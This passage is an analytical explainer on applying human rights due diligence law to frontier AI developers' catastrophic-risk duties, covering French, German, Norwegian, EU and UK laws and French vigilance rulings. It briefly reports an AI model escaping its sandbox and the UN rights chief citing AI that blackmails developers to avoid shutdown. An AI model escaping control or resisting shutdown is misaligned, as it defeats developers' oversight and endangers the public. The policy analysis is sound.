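# Could human rights due diligence law structure frontier AI developers' duties on catastrophic risk?

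## What is human rights due diligence, and why consider it for frontier AI?

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its actual and potential harm to people's rights. The standard comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), which contains 31 principles for states and companies. John Ruggie, a political scientist, wrote them as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject and presented them in his final report, which summarised six years of work. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011.

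The principles are not binding and create no new obligations in international law, but some legislatures have since written the process into law. France did so in 2017, and the European Union followed in 2024 with a directive that it narrowed in February 2026.

### The cycle

The process has four steps, which match the verbs in its definition: identify, prevent, mitigate and account for harm. To identify harm, a company works out whom its activities could hurt and how, by consulting experts and the people who could be affected. To prevent or mitigate it, the company makes someone with enough authority responsible for acting on the findings, provides a budget, and stops the harm from happening or at least reduces it. To account for harm, the company checks whether its measures worked and tells outsiders what it did. Where the risk is severe, it should publish formal reports.

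Under the United Nations commentary on the principles, a company should repeat the assessment before any new activity, before a major decision such as a product launch, when conditions around it change, and periodically for as long as the activity lasts.

Lawyers call the harm an adverse impact, meaning anything that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two covenants that followed it, plus core labour rights. They include the right to life, so an event that kills many people is an adverse impact under any interpretation. A company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied.

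Remediation means repairing a harm that has already occurred, for example through compensation or restitution. Under the Guiding Principles, it is a separate duty from due diligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidelines for multinational companies follow the same model, added remediation as a step in its 2018 due diligence guidance, and it issued guidance specific to AI in 2026. Whether remediation is a separate duty or a step in due diligence is mostly a matter of classification for a clothing factory, but it matters more for a harm that nobody could put right afterwards.

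### Risk to people, not to the company

Human rights due diligence protects the people whose rights are at stake, whereas ordinary business due diligence protects the company that does it, as when a buyer inspects a firm's accounts to avoid overpaying. A company may make human rights due diligence part of its general risk management, but only if that system also covers risks to those people.

Human rights due diligence assesses risks to people, which can differ from risks to the company. A chemical leak that kills villagers far from any effective court may cost the company very little, while a trademark dispute may cost it a great deal and injure no one. For an AI developer, a human rights assessment would cover the risk that someone uses a released model to build a weapon, but not the risk of losing customers by delaying the release.

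### Three kinds of involvement

What a company should do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business partner.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Must it provide remediation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | A manufacturer exposes its own workers to toxic fumes | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | A clothing brand brings a deadline forward at the last minute, and its supplier forces staff to work through the night | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Yes |
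| Direct link | A supplier breaks its contract with the brand and passes the sewing to a workshop that employs children | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may take part |

Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A brand has leverage over a supplier that depends on its orders. A developer has some leverage over a customer who uses a model through the developer's servers, and much less over a stranger who has downloaded a copy. Which row fits a developer whose customer uses a model in an attack is debatable, and much depends on the answer.

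### An obligation of means

Due diligence is an obligation of means, which is a duty to take reasonable measures rather than to achieve a result. Similarly, a doctor must treat a patient competently but is not obliged to cure them.

The United Nations commentary contains the same idea without the label. A company that has done proper due diligence can answer a legal claim by showing that it took "every reasonable step" to avoid involvement in the abuse. According to the commentary, however, this will not automatically clear the company of liability, and even the best policies will miss some harms.

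A company can breach a due diligence duty before anything has gone wrong, because it never looked for the risk or looked and did nothing. That is attractive for rare disasters, where the first accident might also be the worst. But reasonable measures sometimes fail, so a catastrophe can still happen when a company has complied in full.

### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning.

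Such a model may have a dangerous capability, meaning one that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. A misaligned model can do damage even without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A misaligned model can do more damage if it also has dangerous capabilities.

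Catastrophic risk, in general terms, is a risk of mass death or comparable damage from one event or chain of events. The California Legislature set a numerical threshold. Under SB 53 the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

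- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

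This threshold is far below human extinction, and a large industrial accident would meet it. It also only partly overlaps with the concept of an adverse impact. A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property could count as catastrophic in California even if it left nobody's rights much worse off. A model that slowly denied a million people fair access to work would not count, because the harm would not come from a single incident. A due diligence duty based on human rights would cover the second case but not the first.

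### Why bring the two together

The case for applying human rights due diligence to frontier AI rests mainly on who understands the hazard. A regulator that understands a hazard can write a specific rule, such as a maximum level of lead in paint. When the company understands the hazard much better than the regulator does, a specific rule is likely to be wrong or soon out of date. Due diligence law deals with this by requiring the company to find out what harm it may do, act on what it finds and show what it has done. A court or public authority can then judge whether the effort was good enough.

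Frontier AI has the same imbalance of knowledge, and it is probably more severe. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do (ARI, 2026). In a 2024 open letter, quoted in a California Assembly committee's staff analysis of an earlier bill, current and former OpenAI employees described AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. The California legislators who passed SB 53 gave the need for timely and accurate information as one of their reasons. They too left large developers to write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them.

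The imbalance also supports an argument against due diligence. ARI and its co-signatories concluded from it that government rather than the companies should set binding safety standards, and that independent audits should be compulsory. Companies that design their own risk assessments can design them to find little. Judges deciding what was reasonable will also tend to look at what other companies do, which gives the leading firms a large say in the standard when there are only a handful of them. Due diligence law needs to address these problems, whether through outside auditors, courts willing to look beyond a company's documents, or fixed minimum rules alongside the general duty.

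### The UN's warning and an older complaint

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, supported the idea in his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said that he shared the worry of people inside the industry that AI might become "an existential risk to humanity". He described a system that breaks out of its test environment, or blackmails its developers to stop them switching it off, as "AI that is too powerful" (Türk, 2026, in *HRC 63*). He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and he called for independent verification.

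A week later, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he published an open letter asking states that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to mandate human rights due diligence.

A red line forbids a result however hard the company tried to avoid it, while due diligence requires the company to try. Türk asked for both, which suggests he does not expect due diligence to be enough by itself, though he did not explain how the two should fit together. He was also vague about the danger. When reporters asked, a spokeswoman for his office mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such disruption is serious but well short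 of extinction. The Council cannot bind states in any case, and the statements are better evidence of where human rights officials now stand than of what the law requires.

Their position has changed quickly. At the UN's business and human rights forum in November 2025, Türk warned that companies or politicians might exploit generative AI to "manipulate, distort and distract", according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*. In February 2026 he focused on inequality, bias and real-world harm, according to Sharma (2026), *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*.

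Those earlier themes are closer to what human rights advocates have usually said about AI. Many have complained that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms through biased decisions, surveillance or lost work. The Institute for Human Rights and Business makes a mild version of this complaint in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023). It introduces uncontrolled AI as a threat that some scientists rank with climate change or nuclear war, then turns to disinformation, privacy, discrimination and job losses. It also says that governments and companies had given human rights little place in their plans for AI, and calls this an oversight.

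The divide has since narrowed. The same institute, IHRB, included loss of control among the possible causes of large-scale harm in its 2026 *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the two communities still work largely apart. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group for the technology sector, compared a human rights letter with 84 signatories to three other recent open letters on AI, one of them signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies. He found shared worries about the pace of development and support for independent oversight, but few signatories in common and different priorities.

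A due diligence duty would cover all human rights, so it would not force a choice between present and future harm. Present harms could still be neglected, though, if companies must address the most severe impacts first and extinction always ranks as the most severe. A person whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job might then wait a long time for attention.

A more basic difficulty is that Ruggie wrote with mines, factories and suppliers in mind. The first step of his cycle aims at "specific impacts on specific people", whom the company can usually find and consult, and if prevention fails there is usually someone left to compensate. If a pandemic began with a model's help, its victims could not have been identified beforehand, and there might be no adequate remedy afterwards. The question here is whether the cycle can cover such a harm, and what legislators would have to change for it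 to do so.

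## Which due diligence laws reach frontier developers today?

Google and Microsoft already have due diligence duties under German and Norwegian law. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have none in 2025, though both will probably come under the European Union's directive when it starts to apply in July 2029. Mistral, the leading French developer, is probably too small for any of these laws. Legislators wrote the laws mainly with goods and suppliers in mind, so a law can apply to a developer but have little bearing on what its models might do.

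### Four laws compared

| Law | Which companies | Which harm | How far along the value chain | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France: duty of vigilance law (2017) | Registered office in France, and at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Serious harm to human rights, health, safety or the environment | The company, the companies it controls, and suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship | Since 2017 |
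| Germany: Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (2021) | Head office or branch in Germany, and at least 1,000 employees there | Listed human rights, many of them connected with work, and some environmental harm | Its own business and direct suppliers; indirect suppliers where it has evidence of a problem | Since 2023 for the largest companies, 2024 for the rest |
| Norway: Transparency Act | Resident in Norway, or selling there and liable to tax there. Must meet two of three tests: revenue above NOK 70 million, balance sheet above NOK 35 million, 50 full-time employees | Harm to human rights and decent working conditions | Its own conduct, its supply chain and other firms that supply it | Since 2022 |
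| EU: Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), as amended in 2026 | EU companies: more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. Others: more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Listed human rights and environmental harm | Its own operations, subsidiaries and upstream partners; downstream, only distribution, transport and storage | National laws due by 26 July 2028, duties from 26 July 2029 |

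*Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston 2025), the source for the German and Norwegian thresholds, examines how more than a dozen such laws apply to AI companies. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has no comparable federal law. A 2010 California law requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery in their direct supply chains, but it covers only "tangible goods", which Johnston reads as excluding AI services.

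### The EU directive after Omnibus I

The widest of the four laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), or CSDDD. As adopted in 2024, it covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Its preamble mainly cites the burden on business and the view that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains and the greatest impact on human rights. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of companies still covered at 2,907.

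The test for companies from outside the EU depends only on their turnover within the EU, not on how many people they employ. This matters for AI because a developer can earn billions with a small staff. A company has duties only if it meets the test in two consecutive financial years, and the test uses turnover from the year before last. If a developer's financial year is the calendar year, its EU turnover in 2027 would therefore help determine whether it has duties in July 2029. The test applies to a corporate group as a whole, through its ultimate parent company.

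The CSDDD is a directive, so it binds states, which must write its rules into national law. No developer will have duties under it until those national laws apply, and companies need to report only on financial years that start in 2030 or later.

Omnibus I may also weaken the older laws. Member states cannot use the CSDDD to justify lowering existing protection, but a new exception lets them adjust their own due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match it. France and Germany could both use this exception to raise their thresholds.

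### Testing the developers

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pass the EU turnover test easily. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the annual report that Johnston cites, and Microsoft earns tens of billions of dollars a year in Europe. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon reported sales of about $41 billion in Germany alone, and Meta reported about $38 billion from Europe, including some countries outside the EU.

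Whether a national law covers a company depends on the company's local presence. Johnston found that Google had more than 2,500 employees in Germany and Microsoft about 3,000, enough for the German act to apply, and that both had offices in Norway. If Germany raised its threshold to the EU's 5,000 employees, neither company would meet it on those headcounts, which date from 2021 and 2023. Amazon employs tens of thousands of people in Germany, mostly in warehouses, so it would meet either threshold. Whether the German and Norwegian laws cover Meta depends on its local staff and tax presence, which can't be determined from its worldwide accounts.

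The French law applies to companies with a registered office in France, so it does not bind a US parent company. A French subsidiary with at least 5,000 employees would have to publish a vigilance plan, which maps serious risks and sets out the company's measures against them. Amazon's French warehouse business is the most likely candidate. But such a plan covers the subsidiary and the companies it controls, so it would not extend to models that the parent trains in the United States.

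It is harder to tell whether these laws cover OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Johnston, in 2025 neither had enough employees in Germany for the German act to apply, or enough physical presence in Norway for the Norwegian one. The EU test requires €1.5 billion in EU revenue, and OpenAI had not published its European revenue. Its worldwide revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, so about a sixth of that would have had to come from the EU. Johnston thought that both companies would soon pass the old €450 million threshold. The new one is more than three times as high, but revenue has grown faster than that. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 showed $17 billion in worldwide revenue for a single quarter. At that rate, Anthropic would need less than 3% of its sales to come from the EU to reach the new threshold.

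Unlike the others, Mistral has a registered office in France, but it had only hundreds of employees in 2025. As an EU company, it would need both 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover to come under the directive. An American competitor of the same size could come under it through European sales alone, so the test is easier on European developers than on foreign ones. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in California's SB 53, would not have this effect.

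A developer outside all four laws may still be affected by them through its customers. The German insurer Allianz uses a customised version of ChatGPT, and Volkswagen has built ChatGPT into its cars. Johnston argues that such companies must examine OpenAI as a supplier. A customer could in principle ask about the model's safety as well as working conditions, because the CSDDD's upstream chain includes the design and development of a product or service. But a single insurer has little leverage over a frontier developer. Under Omnibus I, companies may also request information from partners only where it is necessary, and from partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only where they cannot reasonably get it elsewhere.

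### Minerals, labour and energy

These laws are most useful for harm that occurs before a model reaches users. Johnston describes low-paid workers in Kenya who processed violent text for OpenAI, abusive labour practices in the mining of rare earth metals for computer chips, and the carbon emissions from training. BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, lists similar risks for technology companies: cobalt and lithium from countries with poor human rights records, content moderators exposed to disturbing material, and the environmental effects of data centres. Most of these problems would be familiar to compliance staff at a garment company, and the usual methods of supplier codes, audits and complaint channels suit them fairly well.

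When Microsoft owns a data centre and leases it to OpenAI, it is unclear whether the laws make OpenAI responsible for the labour used to make the chips. Johnston thinks they should, but that companies could avoid the question.

Catastrophic risk is mostly downstream, in what a finished model does or helps someone do. Johnston concludes that existing supply chain laws "do not meaningfully address" downstream harm. Developers' own documents have often paid more attention to this harm than to suppliers. In 2025 Johnston found no readily apparent supplier code at Anthropic, whose published commitments dealt with harm from the use of AI. OpenAI had a supplier code but published no meaningful data on whether suppliers followed it. A developer with a detailed safety framework could therefore still fall short of its due diligence duties, and an excellent record on cobalt sourcing would not ensure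 that it had a plan for a model that can help make a pathogen.

### What customers do with a model

The CSDDD limits a company's responsibility for its business partners to the "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain runs from the extraction of raw materials to the development of the product or service. Downstream, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company or on its behalf.

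This part of the law therefore requires a car maker to look at the firm that ships its cars, but not at how people drive them. For an AI developer, a platform that distributes its model on its behalf might count as a downstream partner. A customer who uses the model to plan an attack on a power grid would not, because using a product isn't distributing, transporting or storing it. The downstream part of the definition also refers only to products, while the upstream part refers to goods and services. Most people use frontier models as a service that runs on someone else's servers, so even a company that resells access might fall outside the chain.

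The definition also excludes the distribution of products subject to EU export controls, or to controls on weapons, once the authorities have authorised the export. If the EU placed the most dangerous models under export control, the directive could cover their distribution less fully than that of harmless models.

The omission of product use was deliberate. *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of* (Allison-Hope and Pielemeier, 2025) traces the narrow wording to a compromise with European manufacturers, who feared liability for what third parties did. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-governmental organisation, had called for the directive to cover harm from the use of technology products, whether by the company or by others. Van den Berghe and colleagues still consider the omission of harm from the use, sale and disposal of products an important gap.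 The University of Oslo's *Sustainability Check* makes the same criticism about the technology sector, with surveillance tools as its example. The gap is wider for AI than for most goods, because the worst harms from a product such as a shirt usually occur before it is sold.

The European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether the definition needs revision, so the downstream chain is likely to stay as it is for at least the first two years of the directive's operation.

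### Training and release as a company's own operations

The chain of activities limits only what a company must do about its business partners. The EU directive also makes companies responsible for harm connected with their own operations, a term it does not define. If training and releasing a model are among a developer's own operations, the directive still covers at least some of the harm that follows.

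Allison-Hope and Pielemeier argue that the directive covers harm from the use of a company's products, because a company's own operations include whatever it does directly, such as designing a product, selling it and placing it on the market. They rely on the Commission's official answers to questions about the directive, in which the Commission distinguished the short list of downstream partner activities from the effects of products through their use. For those effects, companies must identify harm "linked to their own operations" and change their plans where necessary, including "the design of products/services". BSR draws the same conclusion from this guidance, and its examples include the design of AI systems that may produce biased results and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution.

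VCI, the German chemical industry association, disagrees. Its July response to the Commission, *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), maintains that harm by actors beyond the chain of activities is out of scope, and that making and selling a product "shall therefore not constitute causation" of that harm. Chemical companies have an obvious interest in this view, since many of their products are dangerous if misused. The argument still has some force, because legislators deliberately left product use out of the chain, and this limit would achieve little if every harmful use could be brought back in as a consequence of the company's design and sales decisions.

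The wording that remains after Omnibus I nevertheless seems to favour the broader reading. The European Union's definition of the stakeholders a company may have to consult includes people whose rights could be "directly affected by the products, services and operations of the company". The company must also consider the risk factors of its products and services. Both provisions would be odd if a company's responsibility for a product always ended at the sale.

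How much depends on this dispute varies with how a model causes harm:

- A model that breaks out of a test environment before release, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, does damage during the developer's own work. No customer is involved, so even VCI's reading should leave this case within the directive.
- When a customer misuses a model through the developer's servers, the developer is running the model at that moment, and can monitor the customer or cut off access. It is reasonable to treat this as part of the developer's operations, though VCI would probably attribute the harm to the customer.
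- When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that anyone needs to run a copy, its involvement may end with publication. Any duty then has to rest on the decision to release, and on VCI's reading there would be none.

Misalignment during development is therefore the easiest catastrophic risk to bring under the directive. Misuse of a downloadable model is the hardest, which is awkward because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

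The Commission must publish its general due diligence guidelines by 26 July 2027. IHRB (2026) observes that much of the detail that will determine whether the directive works is now left to them. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on what counts as a company's own operations.

### Does the right to life cover mass casualties?

The directive also limits the kinds of harm it covers. Its annex lists the relevant human rights, the first of which is the right to life, as protected by Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Unlike SB 53, the directive sets no minimum number of casualties, and it covers potential as well as actual harm.

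Listing also makes the directive easier to apply to AI, because harm to a listed right can count even if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the risk. Foreseeability is one of the conditions for a right that is protected by a treaty in the annex but is not listed. A developer therefore could not escape the definition by arguing that nobody had foreseen a particular kind of attack, although foreseeability would probably matter again when a court considered which precautions were reasonable.

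The difficulty is that an adverse human rights impact has to result from an "abuse" of a right. For the right to life, the annex gives only one example, in which security guards kill someone because the company failed to instruct or control them, though it states that abuse is not restricted to such cases. A misaligned model that kills people while working for its developer would be fairly close to this example, since the developer put the model to work without adequate control. A case in which a terrorist gets help from a model is further from it. The terrorist plainly abuses the right to life, but the company did not hire the terrorist, so a court would have to find the connection in the design or release of the model.

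Mass-casualty risk therefore fits fairly easily within the list of harms. The argument is weaker in linking the deaths to the developer's own operations.

### The AI Act and room for national laws

The EU's AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models, some of which overlap with those in the CSDDD. Under Article 1(3) of the CSDDD, if the directive conflicts with another EU law that pursues the same objectives and contains more extensive or more specific obligations, the other law prevails. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, an analysis from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), warns that developers may argue that complying with the AI Act also satisfies their due diligence duties.

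This looks weak as a general defence, because the other law prevails only to the extent of the conflict, and there is no conflict if a company can comply with both laws. In BIICL's example, a large company that provides a high-risk AI system for use in employment need not consult workers under the AI Act, but may have to under the CSDDD. BIICL thinks the CSDDD should arguably prevail there.

The AI Act governs the placing of AI systems on the EU market and their use, while the CSDDD, as Allison-Hope and Pielemeier point out, extends to a covered company's operations worldwide. A model that a developer trains in California and uses only internally could therefore fall within the CSDDD. This worldwide reach may be the directive's most useful addition for catastrophic risk.

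Omnibus I also lets member states go further in some respects. They may not impose different general duties on the core steps of due diligence, but they may adopt more specific rules, including rules for particular "products, services or situations". The amending directive's preamble mentions "emerging specific risks" as a reason for this freedom, and excludes national rules that regulate due diligence across an entire sector. A due diligence law for frontier models might qualify as a rule about a specific product, but a law for the whole AI industry would not. The AI Act could still be an obstacle, because it is meant to harmonise AI rules across the EU.

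### The United Kingdom's plan

The UK government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would introduce its own due diligence law. The law would apply to UK businesses with more than £350 million in worldwide turnover and to foreign businesses with more than £350 million in UK turnover, according to the trade minister's statement, *Responsible Business Conduct* (Sarwar, 2026). That is roughly a quarter of the EU's turnover threshold, and the statement mentions no minimum number of employees. Alphabet, which owns London-based Google DeepMind, would almost certainly be covered, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably would be too.

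Companies would have to look for possible human rights abuses and worker exploitation "within their operations and supply chains", and act on what they find. That phrase omits the use of products, so the dispute over a company's own operations could arise again in Britain. Advocates of a broad duty could point to the government's promise to align the law with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines, which cover harm a company contributes to through its products.

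Politically, a narrower law looks more likely. The government presented the plan mainly as a response to forced labour, and a parliamentary committee welcomed it on the same terms (UK Parliament, *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports*, 2026). Campaigners fear that the duty could end up covering only forced labour. Writing for the garment workers' group Labour Behind the Label, Ivanova (*One step closer to corporate responsibility*, 2026) insists that it must also cover abuses such as unpaid wages and unsafe workplaces, and criticises the lack of attention to environmental harm. Neither she nor the minister mentions AI.

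The one enforcement power that Sarwar describes would let a regulator order companies to take goods off the market in Great Britain if they were made with forced labour, so it would not help against a dangerous model. The government has not published a bill but promises to introduce the measures "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

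## What have courts ordered under vigilance laws?

By March 2026 French courts had ruled against two companies under the vigilance law of 2017. They ordered La Poste, the state-owned postal company, to improve its vigilance plan. They also ordered the cosmetics group Yves Rocher to pay about €88,000 in damages after a Turkish subsidiary dismissed trade union members. Procedural disputes delayed other claims for years. Neither successful case involved technology, but in both, judges examined how the company had identified its own risks. A frontier developer under a similar law would face the same examination.

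### Two kinds of claim

The French Commercial Code requires a vigilance plan to have five parts, according to the text reproduced in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), a press release from the Paris Judicial Court:

1. a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks risks;
2. regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, in line with the risk map;
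3. suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. an alert mechanism through which people can report risks, which the company must draw up together with its trade unions;
5. a system for monitoring whether the measures work.

Anyone with a legal interest in the matter, such as a union or an association, can ask the court for an injunction ordering a company to comply. The claimant must first send the company a formal notice, a letter setting out what is wrong, and can sue if the company has not complied within three months. The claimant does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm. The court can attach a penalty that grows with each day of delay, and a judge can also hear the claim in a faster summary procedure.

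The other claim is for damages. It requires no formal notice, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *France* (2026), but the claimant must prove a breach of the vigilance duty, harm, and a causal link between them. The company must then compensate the claimant for the harm it could have avoided by complying.

Parliament also provided for a civil fine, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck it down, according to Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024). Enforcement therefore depends on people willing to sue.

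### La Poste: a risk map that was too general

The postal workers' union SUD PTT challenged the vigilance plan of La Poste, which employed nearly 250,000 people. The union sent three formal notices between July 2020 and May 2021, then sued in December 2021, seeking an injunction with a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay. It was particularly worried about subcontracted parcel delivery. Undocumented workers had gone on strike at several depots, and an undeclared worker had died after an accident in 2012.

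The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2023) began its judgment of 5 December 2023 with the risk map, because the other parts of the vigilance plan depend on it.

La Poste had first estimated how likely and how severe each risk would be if it took no precautions, which it called the gross risk. It then adjusted for its existing precautions to get the net risk, which it used to rank the risks. Nearly all of them were rated minor, limited or under control.

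The court thought the descriptions far too general. The entry on discrimination, for example, listed sex, age, health, disability, sexual orientation, origin and beliefs, a list that would apply to almost any employer. The map did not show which of La Poste's activities or organisational features made a particular harm likely. For French suppliers, La Poste had relied on a standards body's general ranking of 118 economic sectors and picked the ones it considered most relevant.

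The court also objected to the use of net risk, meaning risk after allowing for precautions. Every risk came out low, so the ranking no longer showed where the company most needed to act. The method was also partly circular, because the plan then presented the same precautions as the response to the risks.

An AI developer could easily make this mistake by reporting that misuse of its model for biological weapons is a low risk because its filters block most harmful requests. Under the court's reasoning, the developer would first have to show how serious the risk would be without the filters, so that a reader could tell how much the low rating depends on them.

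The map's weakness affected the rest of the plan. The court welcomed the checks on drivers' licences and alcohol levels in La Poste's site inspections, but road safety did not appear on the risk map. The court therefore could not tell whether La Poste had directed its checks at its worst risks.

The court also found La Poste's alert mechanism inadequate because the company had not drawn it up together with the unions, and held that asking for their opinion on a finished design was not enough. La Poste had adapted an existing whistleblowing system and presented it to the unions at a meeting in July 2019. Only two of the slides dealt with the mechanism, and La Poste produced no minutes to show that the unions had been able to discuss it.

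La Poste's monitoring report was mainly a table of figures on matters such as absenteeism, accidents, energy use and supplier audits. Its commentary covered gender equality, the employment of disabled people and the company's ratings from outside agencies. The court considered the report useless for judging whether the precautions had worked.

### What the court would not order

The court ordered La Poste to produce a proper risk map, assess its subcontractors against it, complete the alert mechanism after working with the unions, and publish a real monitoring system. It declined to impose a daily penalty at that stage because La Poste revised its plan every year and the 2021 version was noticeably better than the 2020 version.

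The court also refused to choose the precautions itself. One of the union's requests was that La Poste cancel the contract of any subcontractor that used undeclared workers. The court said the law lets a judge require suitable precautions but not dictate them in detail. It mentioned a press report that some workers without papers had kept working at a site after the subcontractor employing them lost its contract. It left the company and its stakeholders to decide, as a question of strategy, whether to cancel immediately or start with a warning and financial penalties.

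If courts took the same approach to AI, they could order a developer to assess a dangerous capability properly, but probably not to delay a release or adopt a particular safeguard. A judge might be able to do more to enforce the developer's own plan, since the law requires companies to carry out their plans effectively. But the union's claim that La Poste had not done so also failed, partly because La Poste had published no precise account of the measures in question. A company can apparently make this kind of claim harder to prove by reporting very little.

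The union also wanted a list of all regular suppliers and subcontractors. The court refused, citing trade secrets and finding that the plan could work without the list. It held that a company may keep its detailed risk map confidential as long as the published version identifies the risks precisely. This rule seems workable for AI. A developer could disclose that a model gives substantial help with a class of pathogens without publishing the experiments that showed it.

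### The appeal

La Poste appealed in March 2024, disputing several points of interpretation and pointing out that the government had never issued a decree on how to apply the law (La Poste, 2024). The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on 17 June 2025. In its press release on the ruling, *PREMIER ARRET AU FOND DE LA CHAMBRE 5-12 DE LA COUR D'APPEL* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2025), the court explained that a company need not publish every risk but must highlight the most serious and most likely ones.

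The law firm Gide gives translated extracts in *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance” Law*. The company must rank its risks "separately and independently of the measures implemented", which confirms the objection to net risk. It also bears the burden of proving that it consulted the unions on the alert mechanism, but it has no obligation to consult stakeholders when it draws up the risk map. This last point is a weakness for AI, because it lets a developer decide which dangers matter most before anyone outside the company has a say.

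La Poste (2025) described the outcome as a partial confirmation with no effect on the company, since it had not contested some of the orders and had already carried them out. The union obtained a better document nearly five years after its first notice. Neither court had to decide whether that document made subcontracted workers safer.

### Yves Rocher: the first award of damages

In 2012 the parent company of the Yves Rocher group bought 51% of two Turkish companies that made and sold cosmetics under the Flormar brand. The founder's two sons kept the rest and continued to run the business. In January 2018 the trade union Petrol-İş started recruiting at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul, and by early April 157 of its 379 workers had joined.

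The subsidiary challenged the union's status in court and by September 2018 had dismissed more than 130 union members, about 30% of the workforce. Turkish labour inspectors concluded that management was suppressing the union. The parent company commissioned an audit in July 2018 and took closer control. The subsidiary settled with 126 workers in March 2019 but continued to dismiss union members until July 2019.

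Petrol-İş, 34 former workers and two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sued the parent company in March 2022. Another 47 workers joined in 2023, bringing the number of workers to 81. The claimants also sought an injunction but dropped that request after the group sold the subsidiaries in 2024.

Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied and that its two-year time limit had expired. On 12 March 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) applied French law, because Parliament had clearly meant the duty to protect people harmed abroad. It also rejected a defence that the claims were late under French law, because the five-year limit ran from June 2020, when the company published its plans for 2017 and 2018. The claimants could not have checked the plans before then.

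Most of the workers still received nothing from this case. The settlement had already compensated 72 of them for the same harm, so the court refused to hear their claims. Of the remaining nine, one had already won compensation in Turkey, and two had supplied their identity cards but no statement about how they lost their jobs.

The other six received €8,000 each, made up of €5,000 for the violation of their union rights and €3,000 for the loss of their jobs. They had asked for between €45,000 and €70,000. Petrol-İş received €40,000 and each association a symbolic €1. Allegations about workplace safety and discrimination against women failed for lack of objective evidence.

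### Leaving out the subsidiaries

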